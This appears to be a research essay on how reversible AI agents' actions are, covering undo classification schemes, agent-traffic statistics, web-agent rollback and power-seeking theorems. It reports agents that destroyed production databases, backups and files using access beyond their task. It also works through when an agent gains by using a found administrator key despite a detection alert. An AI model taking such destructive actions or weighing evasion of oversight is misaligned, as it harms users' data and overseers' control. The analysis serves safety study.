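In Git, the standard way to undo an ordinary commit restored everything that was measured. But when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the same procedure restored the files and the history but not the markers Git uses to record that a merge is in progress. And if a colleague had committed something in the meantime, the instruction to go back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place. The tool's draft label, R1, is right immediately after an ordinary commit but can become wrong as soon as somebody else does some work.

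The browser experiment was about closing a tab that contains a half-written text. Reopening the tab brought back the text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting, was lost in all three. If the page itself had saved every keystroke on the computer, the text came back in all three. The browsers needed different test methods, so the comparison doesn't show that Safari is worse. It does show that closing a tab can be undoable on one page and irreversible on another. (Going back on a live website raises further problems.)

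Waghmare and Sufi chose these tests to probe particular labels, used made-up files and never had two people editing at the same time. The experiments show ways an undo can fail, but not how often undos fail in ordinary work.

### Other ways to sort the same actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who changes their mind while an agent is halfway through a task. They separate the agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from what the agent has done to the world. Actions on the world fall into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. (Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is true of deleting a file. Here the word covers only actions that change nothing.)

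By definition, if a compensable action conflicts with the user's new request, no planning method can avoid the resulting loss, and if an irreversible action does, the agent can't fully meet the request. In 1,008 runs of DeepSeek-V3 with simulated tools, the user contradicted the agent's first hard-to-undo step just after the agent took it. Rolling back only to the earliest conflicting action scored about the same as starting again (3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point quality scale) and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run instead of 11.41. Rollback scored 3.70 when every tool's actions could be undone and between 2.84 and 3.06 in the other settings. Irreversibility doesn't explain the whole drop, because agents that knew about the change from the beginning also did somewhat worse in those settings.

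Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a score from 0 to 1 instead of classes. Before the agent makes a call that changes something, their program looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it, using relations that a person has written down for each tool. Each step gets a score φ:

- φ = w if the tool has an exact inverse, where w is the person's confidence in the annotation
- φ = w if the tool has an inverse that works only under some condition and the condition holds now, and 0 if it doesn't
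- φ = w(1 − l) if another tool compensates for the effect with a fractional loss l
- φ = 0 if the tool uses up something irreplaceable or has an effect outside the system

The sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step. The program blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. A booking with a confidence of 0.9 and a cancellation loss of 0.1 scores 0.81, so the agent may make it.

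The formula treats uncertainty about whether an undo will work as equivalent to a known fee for undoing, but a single fee matters far less to a patient agent than a chance of permanent failure. The formula also scores a sequence of steps by its weakest step, so ten fees in a row score the same as one.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Task performance improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the retail agents mostly did worse. In retail, the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges, which are legitimate customer requests. An ablation also casts doubt on the airline gains. One version of the gate recognised only unconditional exact inverses, and since the airline's annotations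 contained none, it refused almost every change. This version gained 0.087 over its baseline, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Weak agents may simply do better when something stops them from changing bookings.

The three schemes line up as follows:

| What recovery takes | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | R0 | Idempotent | No score needed |
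| An exact reversal | R1 | Reversible | Up to 1 |
| A substitute, at a cost | R2 | Compensable | Between 0 and 1 |
| Another person or open-ended effort | R3 | No separate class | No separate tier |
| Impossible | R4 | Irreversible | 0 |

Researchers still disagree about how to classify something as common as sending an email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, similarly treats a wrong notification as something a cancellation message can offset. Waghmare and Sufi classify an email that delivers content to an outsider as R4. Nobody thinks the email can be unsent, but they disagree about whether a correction is good enough, which depends on what the email said and what the sender cares about.

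### What agents do in practice

The largest count of agents' actions, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build products on its Claude models. A Claude model assessed each call using the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. It classified 0.8 per cent of the calls as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way.

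Anthropic expects the figures for human oversight to be upper bounds. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported a human who wasn't there. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, and they couldn't tell real actions from tests, so some of the financial trades in the sample may never have happened. The sample also covers only one provider, from late 2025 to early 2026.

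The 0.8 per cent figure is also uncertain. A single call often doesn't show whether there is a backup, or whether customers have already read the page that the agent is about to correct, so a model that reads only that call can err in either direction. Because irreversible calls are rare, even a small error rate matters. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the reversible calls, more than half of the "irreversible" ones would be mistakes. It's safe to conclude that irreversible calls are a small minority in this traffic, but not that their share is 0.8 per cent rather than 0.3 or 2 per cent.

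People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its programming agent, where it can follow whole sessions. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is a sensible way to supervise actions that can be undone, but it offers little protection against irreversible ones, because interrupting the agent after it has sent an email is too late. The agent's own pauses can help. Claude Code stopped to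 ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and about 11 per cent of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation before acting.

### A share of tools and a share of calls

In one study 21.5 per cent of tools are irreversible, while in the other only 0.8 per cent of calls are. The figures differ because a registry counts each tool once, whereas a share of calls counts a tool every time agents use it. In a registry, an account-deletion tool that agents use once a year has the same weight as a file-reading tool that they use thousands of times a day.

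If the two studies had covered the same tools and used the same definitions, the figures would imply that agents use a typical irreversible tool about one thirty-fourth as often as a typical other tool. That's plausible, because an agent usually reads, searches and drafts many times before it sends or publishes. But the studies also differ in method and sample. The registry rates a tool by its most severe possible effect, while Claude judged what each call appeared to do. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where many edits can be undone with version control.

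Zhai and colleagues treat the share of tools that are reversible as if it were the share of actions that are. Their reversibility ratio ρ is the proportion of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible. They conclude that a run of n actions will on average include at least (1 − ρ)n that can't be fully undone. This would be true if agents chose tools at random. An agent with three file tools and one email tool has a ratio of 0.75, so the formula predicts at least 25 emails in 100 calls, but the agent might well make 99 edits and send one email. In Zhai and colleagues' own test scenarios, eight harmless or reversible steps come before the first compensable one.

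The rate also depends on the kind of work. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded benchmark runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 ordinary runs with 8,761 calls, the rules would have stopped the agent for approval 1,904 times, or at 22 per cent of calls. This figure should be higher than Anthropic's, because the stops include compensable and hard-to-recover actions as well as irreversible ones, and because most of the tasks were requests to change something, such as a flight or an order. The share ranged from 5 per cent of calls in travel planning to 41 per cent in workplace messaging, so there may not be one rate at which agents in general take irreversible actions.

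### How a small share adds up

Suppose that each call has a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, independently of all the others. The chance of at least one irreversible action in a run of n calls is then

1 − 0.992ⁿ.

If each call independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, the chance that a run includes at least one irreversible call is about 8 per cent for 10 calls, 55 per cent for 100 and 98 per cent for 500. It passes 50 per cent at 87 calls. The longest turns in Claude Code are also getting longer. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

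It is doubtful, though, that irreversible actions are independent of each other. A coding agent confined to a test machine may never take one, while an agent that answers customers' emails takes one in every run. If one agent in ten made all the irreversible calls, and they were 8 per cent of its calls, the overall share would still be 0.8 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of 100-call runs would contain one. Irreversible actions probably also cluster within a run. An agent that organises an event searches and drafts for a while, then sends the invitations and pays the deposits one after another.

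The average of 0.8 irreversible actions per 100 calls is the same whether or not the actions occur independently of each other. If every run were 100 calls long, the chance that a run contains at least one could be anywhere from 0.8 per cent, if a few runs consisted entirely of irreversible actions, to 80 per cent, if no run had more than one. Anthropic can't link the calls on its API into sessions, so its data don't show where in this range the actual chance falls.

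The 55 per cent is also not the chance of an accident, since most emails to customers are presumably ones that somebody wanted the agent to send. These emails also have little to do with power in the theorems' sense. After sending one, an agent can still do nearly everything it could do before, so for most goals its POWER hardly changes. Its POWER would change a great deal if it revoked its own access to the company's systems, but both actions count equally as irreversible calls.

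### When agents delete things

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to Railway, the company that hosted them. PocketOS's newest remaining usable backup was three months old.

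Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main points. The agent found an access token on the user's machine with the widest permissions Railway offers, and used it to delete a storage volume while trying to fix something unrelated. A person who deletes a volume through Railway's website has 48 hours to undo it. The agent used Railway's API, where deletion was immediate and had no undo option. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

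PocketOS began to rebuild its records by hand. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Few people would have predicted that from Railway's documentation. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer, whose volume was deleted on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The agent couldn't reverse the deletion at PocketOS and, as far as the company's owner could tell, neither could the company. People at Railway could, which makes the deletion R3. Railway has since changed the API so that all deletions can be undone for 48 hours, which gives the same call a return arrow it didn't have a week earlier, even though the agent hasn't changed.

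In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the files were recovered only because the storage service Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't reach.

Other agents destroyed data that could not be fully recovered. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking it for a test copy, and backups recovered only part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the worst loss. An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, and the backup failed, so the show has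 to be edited again.

In some of these cases the agent was wrong about which state it was in. Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test database. Cross also describes a Claude Code session in September 2026 that deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. The test folder contained a Windows junction, which is a folder that points to another place on the disk. The agents in the power-seeking theorems always know which state they are in and where each action leads, so they never take an irreversible action by accident.

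Few agents can repair such mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that keep a memory between tasks, reports that rollback was the rarest capability it found, and rarer still where the agent has to reverse an effect outside its own memory, such as a payment or a deletion. Giving agents more access to backups doesn't fully solve the problem. An action is restorable in Waghmare and Sufi's sense only if the agent can put the old state back itself, but at PocketOS the permission that gave access to the backups also allowed deleting them. An agent can restore backups without being able to delete them if it may read old versions and write them back as new ones, while only a person may remove them.

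## What changes when an agent acts on the live web?

An agent that undoes a change to a file on its own machine can usually check the undo by reading the file. On a website, most of what matters is on a server the agent can't inspect, and other people are using the site at the same time.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides the state of a web environment into two parts. Temporary state includes the page's contents, how far the agent has scrolled and which tabs are open. Persistent state includes the data on the site's servers and the cookies and other records the browser keeps between visits. The agent sees the page and has to infer the rest. A shop's page can look the same on two visits even though another customer has bought the last item in between.

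Researchers therefore often model web tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), as *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) and *WebNavigator* (2026) do. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation, such as the visible page, instead of the state.

The same click can also lead to different places. An MDP can represent random outcomes with fixed probabilities, but those probabilities can change when a site's owners remove a page or rearrange a menu. A theorist can repair the model by including the site's current design and content in the state, but then the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, as with the computer that keeps a log. *WebNavigator*, which builds maps of websites for agents, handles these changes by periodically revisiting every page on the map, repeating every recorded click and deleting whatever no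 longer works.

A way back can therefore disappear while the agent is elsewhere. If it has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing permanently at each step, the chance that it is still there after 20 steps is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. For a patient agent, losing the way back should matter more than taking a long time to return.

Nor can an agent undo disclosure, such as publishing a review. In *WebGuard* (2025), a dataset of actions on 193 websites with risk ratings by people, typing a review is safe as long as the agent doesn't submit it. (Even unsent text can be lost, as the browser tests by Waghmare and Sufi showed.)

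### Going back to an earlier page

Some web agents search by trying an action, looking at the result and, if it is unpromising, going back to try something else. This works only if the state graph has arrows leading back to earlier states, so the difficulties these agents run into are evidence about the graph's shape.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an early web agent that uses tree search. A language model proposes up to five actions at each page, another model call scores the pages, and the program continues from the most promising one. To return to an earlier page, the program resets the site and replays the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

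Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0 to 19.2 per cent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of popular kinds of website. On VisualWebArena, whose tasks also involve images, the rate rose from 18.9 to 26.4 per cent. Koh and colleagues also tried generating several complete attempts and choosing the best. On a subset of 200 tasks, the success rate of this method levelled off at about 30 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for search, so being able to return to an earlier point in an attempt helped.

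A reset lets the agent return to the start from any state. Suppose it restored everything, including the server's data, and every action had a predictable result. If every page were within five clicks of the start, the agent could then get from any state to any other in at most six steps, counting the reset as one, so no action would be irreversible. By the diameter bound, the POWER of any two states could differ by at most 6 per cent of the reward range at γ = 0.99.

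An agent can't reset a live shop. Koh and colleagues say a deployed agent would have to avoid actions such as placing an order. They suggest training a classifier to recognise such actions, but they didn't build one. *Always-On Agents* warns that an agent restored to an earlier point tends to word its requests slightly differently when it repeats them, so a live server treats them as new and may, for example, process a payment twice.

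Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested web agents on live websites in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*. Their program records the address of each page the agent visits. After every action, a language model decides whether to continue or return to an earlier page, and it can choose one several steps back. The browser then opens that page's address. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed in two sets of live-site tasks, averaged over three runs.

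| Model and tasks | Back button only | Best-first search | Explicit rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9 | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1 | 39.8 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5 | 23.8 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, WebVoyager | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.9 |

Rollback did better in every comparison, though its 2.3-point gain in the last row is smaller than the reported spread between runs. Best-first search, Koh and colleagues' method, did not consistently beat the back button here, even though it jumped between pages more often than explicit rollback did.

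A web address identifies a page but not its state, so reopening it doesn't restore a half-completed form or cancel an order. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are irreversible, even with their method. Some views, such as an opened menu, have no address, and *WebNavigator* notes that an agent can reach many of them only by repeating the clicks that produced them.

Dihan and colleagues combine addresses with replay. Their program marks a page as a checkpoint if its address differs from the previous page's and the page looks the same after a refresh. To go back, the program opens the nearest checkpoint in a second tab and repeats only the remaining clicks. Before each click, it checks that the element is still there, with the same label and surroundings. If anything differs, it closes the second tab and gives up, leaving the original tab as it was.

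The program also tries to recognise destructive actions, those that change persistent state. Before acting, it treats clicking most buttons and pressing Enter as suspect, and tries safer actions first. After acting, it examines the requests that the browser sent. If any are of a type that normally changes data, the program discards every earlier page and starts a new search tree from the current one. Only about 37 per cent of the suspect actions turned out to be destructive.

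Starting a new tree is a practical version of grouping states that the agent can move between in both directions. The agent explores freely within a group, then takes a one-way step into the next. But the program misjudges which steps are one-way in some cases. It may treat adding an item to a shopping basket as one-way because this usually changes data on the server, even though the agent can remove the item. It may also miss that opening a message can mark it as read, because the request looks like a simple fetch. The second tab is only a partial safeguard, because both tabs deal with the same server.

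With GPT-4o, this system completed 54.6 per cent of WebArena tasks. On 129 live-site tasks, it completed 63.6 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent for an earlier agent, AgentOccam. The ability to go back explains only part of these results. On a subset of 155 WebArena tasks, the version without tree search scored 54.8 per cent. Adding ordinary tree search lowered the score to 51.6 per cent, and adding checkpoints and the handling of destructive actions left it unchanged. The rule for choosing which action to try next then raised it to 58.7 per cent, and the second tab raised it to 60.0 per cent, a gain of two tasks.

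Dihan and colleagues report that about 40 per cent of successful WebArena tasks "required at least one backtrack". The agent probably didn't need to go back in most of those tasks. If it had needed to, removing the search would have lowered the score by more than 20 percentage points, but the version without search scored only about 5 points lower on the subset. Dihan and colleagues also concede that on a very changeable site every attempt to return may fail. The agent can then only go forward, as in a graph with no return arrows.

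*PrecogUI* (2026) is a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces. It distinguishes pressing Back, Close or Home from restoring a saved state, which only some emulators allow. In controlled tests, between 69.7 and 73.1 per cent of the episodes it counted resumed successfully after one or the other. These figures don't cover effects outside the interface.

An agent can also avoid going back by predicting results before it acts. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, GPT-4o predicts the result of each candidate action, and the agent carries out only the one it chooses. This removes the risk of exploring on the live site, but the agent can't tell from a prediction whether the last item has already been sold.

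Newer models have overtaken the ones in these tests, so the success rates are out of date. But the obstacles to returning to an earlier state come from the websites, and a better model can't restore data that a site has deleted.

### How many options does a page offer?

Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Region4Web*, analysed 2,350 recorded tasks on 137 real websites and found that the median number of actions on a page during a task was 6, and the 90th percentile was 13. The pages seem to give an agent an enormous choice, because they had an average of 2,473 elements each, counting every node in the tree from which the browser builds the page.

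Most actions also make little visible change. In 78 per cent of cases, the next action was on the same page. Of these actions, 52.9 per cent added or removed no elements, and 74.4 per cent changed fewer than 5 per cent of the elements. Many of the actions that added or removed nothing probably still had an effect, since they come from recorded solutions to the tasks. For example, filling in a field adds no elements, and neither does clicking a button that silently saves a setting on the server.

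*WebNavigator* measured branching by crawling WebArena's sites. Its maps range from 16 page views and 19 transitions for a map service to 838 views and 1,659 transitions for a copy of GitLab, which hosts software projects. Across the sites, there are between 1.10 and 1.98 transitions per view, so the maps are almost trees. The paper attributes this to how modern websites guide visitors.

The crawling method is at least part of the reason. It goes only one to three clicks deep, skips external links and dangerous operations such as deleting an account, and clicks only on elements that weren't on the preceding page. If a menu with 20 links appears on all 100 pages of a site, the crawler counts roughly 20 transitions, while a visitor has 2,000. Many of the missing transitions lead back to pages the visitor has already seen. If the crawler's map were treated as the full state graph, there would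 appear to be one-way forks everywhere, as in the toy examples, even on a site where every page links to the homepage.

The maps also depend on how states are described. *WebNavigator* identifies a view by its address and the arrangement of its elements, ignoring their text. The agent therefore stays at the same point on the map when a price changes, but moves to another when a new comment adds elements to the page.

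Most of the apparent choices on a web page don't count as separate options in the power-seeking theorems. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent at a state if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. A logo, a menu entry and a "home" link that all open the homepage are therefore a single option. The theorems compare sets of visit distributions, and each set includes a distribution only once, so extra links to the same place don't increase POWER.

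Suppose a page has 200 links. One permanently closes the agent's account, and the other 199 lead to ten different articles. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, the scaling result guarantees that under at least 10/11 (91 per cent) of the arrangements of rewards, some article gets at least as much reward as closing the account. Counting links instead of destinations would give 199/200, or 99.5 per cent.

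Redundant options can still affect a real agent. Dihan and colleagues merge equivalent suggestions from the language model by adding their scores. In their example, two equivalent actions score 0.4 each and a different action scores 0.5. The merged action scores 0.8 and wins, but without merging, the different action would have had the highest score. Koh and colleagues sample 20 suggestions and keep the five most frequent. In both designs, repeated suggestions give an option an advantage, and the agent never considers most of what is on the page.

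Agents in the theorems also know the whole graph. Web agents usually don't, and giving them a map helps. With GPT-4o, *WebNavigator*, which provides such a map, completed 50 per cent of WebArena's 48 multi-site tasks, compared with 25 per cent for AgentOccam using the same model. On WebArena's copy of the forum site Reddit, extending the map from one click deep to four raised the success rate from 63.2 to 75.5 per cent. The site was the same in both cases, but the deeper map let the agent consider pages it otherwise wouldn't have known about.

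### Which theorems survive when the agent can't see everything?

The policies in the original theorems depend on the state, but a web agent has to choose its actions based on what it has observed so far.

One of the two ways Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument is to attach rewards to observations. In their *Montezuma's Revenge* example, the goal can depend on the player's final screen. The equivalent for a web agent would be a goal that depends on the last page it sees. Differences on the server would then count only if they showed up on that page, so a page that wrongly confirmed an order would meet the goal as well as a correct confirmation would.

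The other way is to count lotteries over outcomes. Every policy produces such a lottery, however little the agent can see, so the scaling result still applies when its usual conditions about copies hold.

However, hidden information makes copies harder to find. Suppose an agent can permanently cancel an order or press one of two buttons, where one buys product X and the other buys product Y. If the agent can see which button buys which product, it can be sure of getting whichever one it chooses. Buying then contains two copies of the option to cancel, and at least two-thirds of the arrangements of rewards rate buying at least as highly as canceling.

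Suppose the site assigns the products to the buttons at random and doesn't label them. Each button then gives X or Y with probability 1/2, so the agent can no longer be certain of a particular outcome if it buys, as it can if it cancels. If a goal assigns 1 to one of the three outcomes and 0 to the others, buying is better in two of the three arrangements. If it assigns 0 to one outcome and 1 to the others, cancelling is better in two of the three. There is therefore no longer a general tendency to favor either choice. With independent, uniform rewards between 0 and 1, cancelling is best for a third of goals when the agent can see the labels and for half of them when it can't.

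Hiding the labels also creates a new incentive to see them. With the same uniform rewards, the agent's expected reward averages 0.75 if it sees the labels and about 0.65 if it doesn't. If looking doesn't itself reduce the reward, it helps with two-thirds of these goals and harms none of them. By the same reasoning, a wide range of goals would give a web agent some reason to want access to a site's server records, even if they gave it no common reason to prefer one page to another.

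A theorist can turn a POMDP back into an MDP by treating the agent's beliefs as its states, where a belief assigns a probability to each hidden state. But there are usually infinitely many beliefs, and the original theorems require finitely many states. The reward for a belief is also an average of the rewards for the hidden states, so the theorist can't freely swap rewards between beliefs. Turner and Tadepalli's most general counting theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but they write that they don't see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

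The bound on how much an agent can lose by making a move it can undo still holds if the agent knows that undoing the move restores the hidden state as well as the page. The agent can then ignore anything it learned on the way and continue with its old plan, so it loses only time.

### When an agent doesn't know whether it is back

Suppose an agent accidentally changes the date of a booking and then changes it back. The page shows the original date, but there is a 1 in 10 chance the site has given the original seat to someone else. Paying for the booking is worth 1 if the seat is still available and 0 if it isn't. Booking with another company is worth 0.95.

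If the agent can't check whether the undo worked, paying has an expected value of 0.9, so it books elsewhere. Even in the nine cases out of ten in which the server has returned to its earlier state, the agent behaves as if the change were irreversible. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid changing the date.

If a confirmation page shows whether the seat is still available, the agent can check before it decides. Its expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995, minus any value lost by checking. When similar losses would continue at every later step, a patient agent loses little by spending time on one check, but it would keep losing value if it could never find out. So whether a web agent's action counts as one that can be undone depends partly on what the site shows.

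The program from Dihan and colleagues may give up on a page that would have worked if something near a button has changed. It may also continue from a state that no longer exists if the page looks right but the server's data has changed. In one of their failed tasks, on the copy of Reddit, entering a web address in the form for a new post leads to a server error, but the error appears only after the agent has also filled in the title and text and submitted the post. The agent can't tell which step caused the error, so it keeps trying the same thing and eventually fails.

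## What changes when other people and agents share the environment?

Other people can change an agent's environment without reacting to the agent, as when a customer takes the seat it wanted while it is correcting its booking. People in an organisation also respond to what the agent does. A manager may approve its purchase, an administrator may withdraw its password, and a finance team may cut its budget if it overspends. Most of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from agents with restricted permissions or some other safeguard. For such agents, many arrows in the state graph exist only while somebody else allows them.

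A Markov decision process (MDP) can include other people if they follow fixed rules, as the ghosts in Pac-Man do. The power-seeking theorems still apply if their conditions hold, but the theorems can support the opposite action.

### Permissions as arrows that other people control

Suppose an agent on a company's server has two first moves. It can open its ordinary workspace, from which it can put the server into either of two permanent configurations. Or it can use an administrator's key it has found to open a console, from which it can choose any of four other permanent configurations. It can't return to the start, and each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

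If nobody reacts, using the key gives the agent more options. The console has four configurations and POWER 4/5, while the workspace has two configurations and POWER 2/3. Every plan through the workspace becomes a plan through the console if we swap the workspace with the console and the workspace's two configurations with two of the console's four. This meets the conditions of Proposition 6.9, the fork result, so at every discount rate, most reward functions favour using the key.

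Now suppose the administrator gets an alert whenever someone opens the console, and always revokes the agent's access before it can change anything. The console then leads only to a permanent locked-out state, so its POWER is 1/2. The workspace offers a copy of that single plan and one more. The same proposition now favours the workspace, again at every discount rate, although the agent has the same key and commands as before.

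If the alert works with probability q, a patient agent uses the key when

(1 − q) × (best console reward) + q × (locked-out reward) > best workspace reward.

Both workspace rewards fall below a number x with probability x², so the share of goals that favour the key is the average of the square of the left-hand side:

(2/3)(1 − q)² + (4/5)q(1 − q) + q²/3.

| How often the administrator notices | POWER of the console | Goals that favour using the key |
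|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 67% |
| One time in ten | 0.77 | 62% |
| Half the time | 0.65 | 45% |
| Always | 0.50 | 33% |

The workspace's POWER stays at 0.67 however often the administrator notices. When the administrator notices between about 36 and 44 per cent of the time, the console has more POWER but the workspace is better for most goals, because a minority of goals gain enough from the console to raise its average. These figures assume the uniform distribution. With an unreliable alert, neither move's set of options contains a copy of the other's, so no ranking holds for every distribution of goals.

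The assumption that nobody notices must also hold at every later step. Suppose the agent gets in unseen, but each later step carries a 1 per cent chance that an audit finds it and locks it out permanently. At γ = 0.99, about half of its discounted future comes before discovery, and the console's POWER is 0.65, slightly below the workspace's. At γ = 0.999, only 9 per cent comes before discovery, and the console's POWER falls to 0.53. In this example, a more patient agent has less to gain from getting in, because it gives more weight to the long period after it is caught.

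Patience has the opposite effect if the penalty is temporary and success is permanent. Suppose the administrator notices nine attempts in ten, suspends the agent for 20 steps each time and then puts it back at the start with the key still working. The agent needs ten attempts on average and spends about 180 steps suspended. That delay is short compared with a horizon of many thousands of steps, most of which the agent can spend in its favourite configuration once it succeeds. Trying is therefore the better choice for about two-thirds of goals, the same share as when nobody is watching. The administrator can prevent these repeated attempts by cancelling the key after the first one.

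People can also add arrows. If the administrator opened the console to any agent that had worked in the workspace for a while, the workspace would lead to all six configurations, and its POWER for a patient agent would approach 6/7. That is more than the agent could get by taking the key, even if it were never caught. Asking for access would then be the power-seeking move in Turner's sense.

All these administrators react to what the agent does. A company may also react to what it thinks the agent's goal is. It might give the console to an agent whose goal is to keep the backups and refuse it to one whose goal is to delete them. This is a deeper problem for the theorems, because their proofs rearrange the rewards while keeping the arrows fixed, and here rearranging the rewards would also change the arrows. An agent that preferred the workspace might be refused the console if its rewards were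 swapped. Adding the agent's record to the state solves the problem if people judge the agent by its past actions, but not if they set its permissions based on tests before deployment, because the graph then depends on the agent's whole policy. That situation needs to be modeled as a game, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

### Does one agent's POWER come at another's expense?

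The agent at the console may or may not have taken anything from the administrator. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient agents gather resources at others' expense, but left open whether and when seeking POWER takes it from others. The evidence they cite comes from two-player experiments in which agents had explicit aims about a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions influence what happens later. An agent that minimised it behaved like an adversary, while agents that maximised it were helpful.

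Thorstad points out that the conjecture comes without an extended argument. He suggests one, which is that an agent that wants to keep its options open would take resources both to do more with them and to stop people from using them against it. He replies that an agent can put itself in the best position to achieve its goals without disempowering anyone, and that whether it disempowers people depends on what its goals are. The administrator who hands over the console is one example.

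Harris and Suo (2022) studied the question experimentally in a three-part series that ends with *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*. They needed a definition of POWER for two agents, which they call H, for human, and A, for AI. The obvious one would assume that both play optimally against each other, but a game can have several such equilibria and there is no general rule for choosing one. They train the agents in turn instead:

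1. They draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent.
2. H learns its best policy while A moves at random, as if the AI hadn't been built yet.
3. They freeze H's policy, and A learns its best policy against it.
4. They let the two policies run together and record what each agent earns from each state.

Each agent's POWER is then calculated as for a single agent, but averaged over many pairs of goals. A's POWER is based on what its optimal policy earns, while H's is based on what its old policy earns after A has adapted to it. The order of training represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem not to change at all. H therefore never learns to respond to A, which causes some of its losses.

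The simplest environment was a 3×3 grid on which each agent could stay put or move one square, giving 81 joint positions. When both agents always had the same rewards, their POWERs were identical in every position. H even had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and A was in the centre (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914), because A, the more capable agent, was working towards the same rewards.

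When the two agents' rewards were independent, the correlation between their POWERs across positions was about −0.5. Positions that were good for A tended to be bad for H, even though their goals were unrelated and they could pass through each other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". To remove it, they had to give the agents the same reward function in about a fifth of draws, though that figure depends on how one mixes identical and independent rewards.

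This result depends on what "unrelated goals" means in these experiments. Each agent has its own reward for every *pair* of positions, so when A steps sideways, all of H's rewards change. Agents with unrelated goals in this sense still care what the other does. If each agent's reward depended only on its own square, then without collisions A couldn't affect H at all. Each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation across all 81 pairs of positions would be exactly zero. So the negative correlation requires agents that care about the same facts but want different things from them. An agent that reconciles invoices and a colleague who writes reports may share very few such facts, while two agents that edit the same file share many.

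### What collisions and corridors add

The last part of the series moves to a 31-cell maze with junctions, corridors and dead ends. Harris and Suo kept the agents' goals independent and ran the maze twice, once allowing the agents to share a cell and once not. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWERs.

| Agents | Can share a cell | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
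| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When short-sighted agents could share a cell, H had less POWER with A at a junction (0.653) than with A in a nearby corridor cell (0.680). When the agents could block each other, H had more POWER with A at the junction (0.651) than with A in the corridor cell (0.640), because there A was right next to H and in its way. Being adjacent was bad for both agents, and their shared interest in keeping apart made the correlation less negative.

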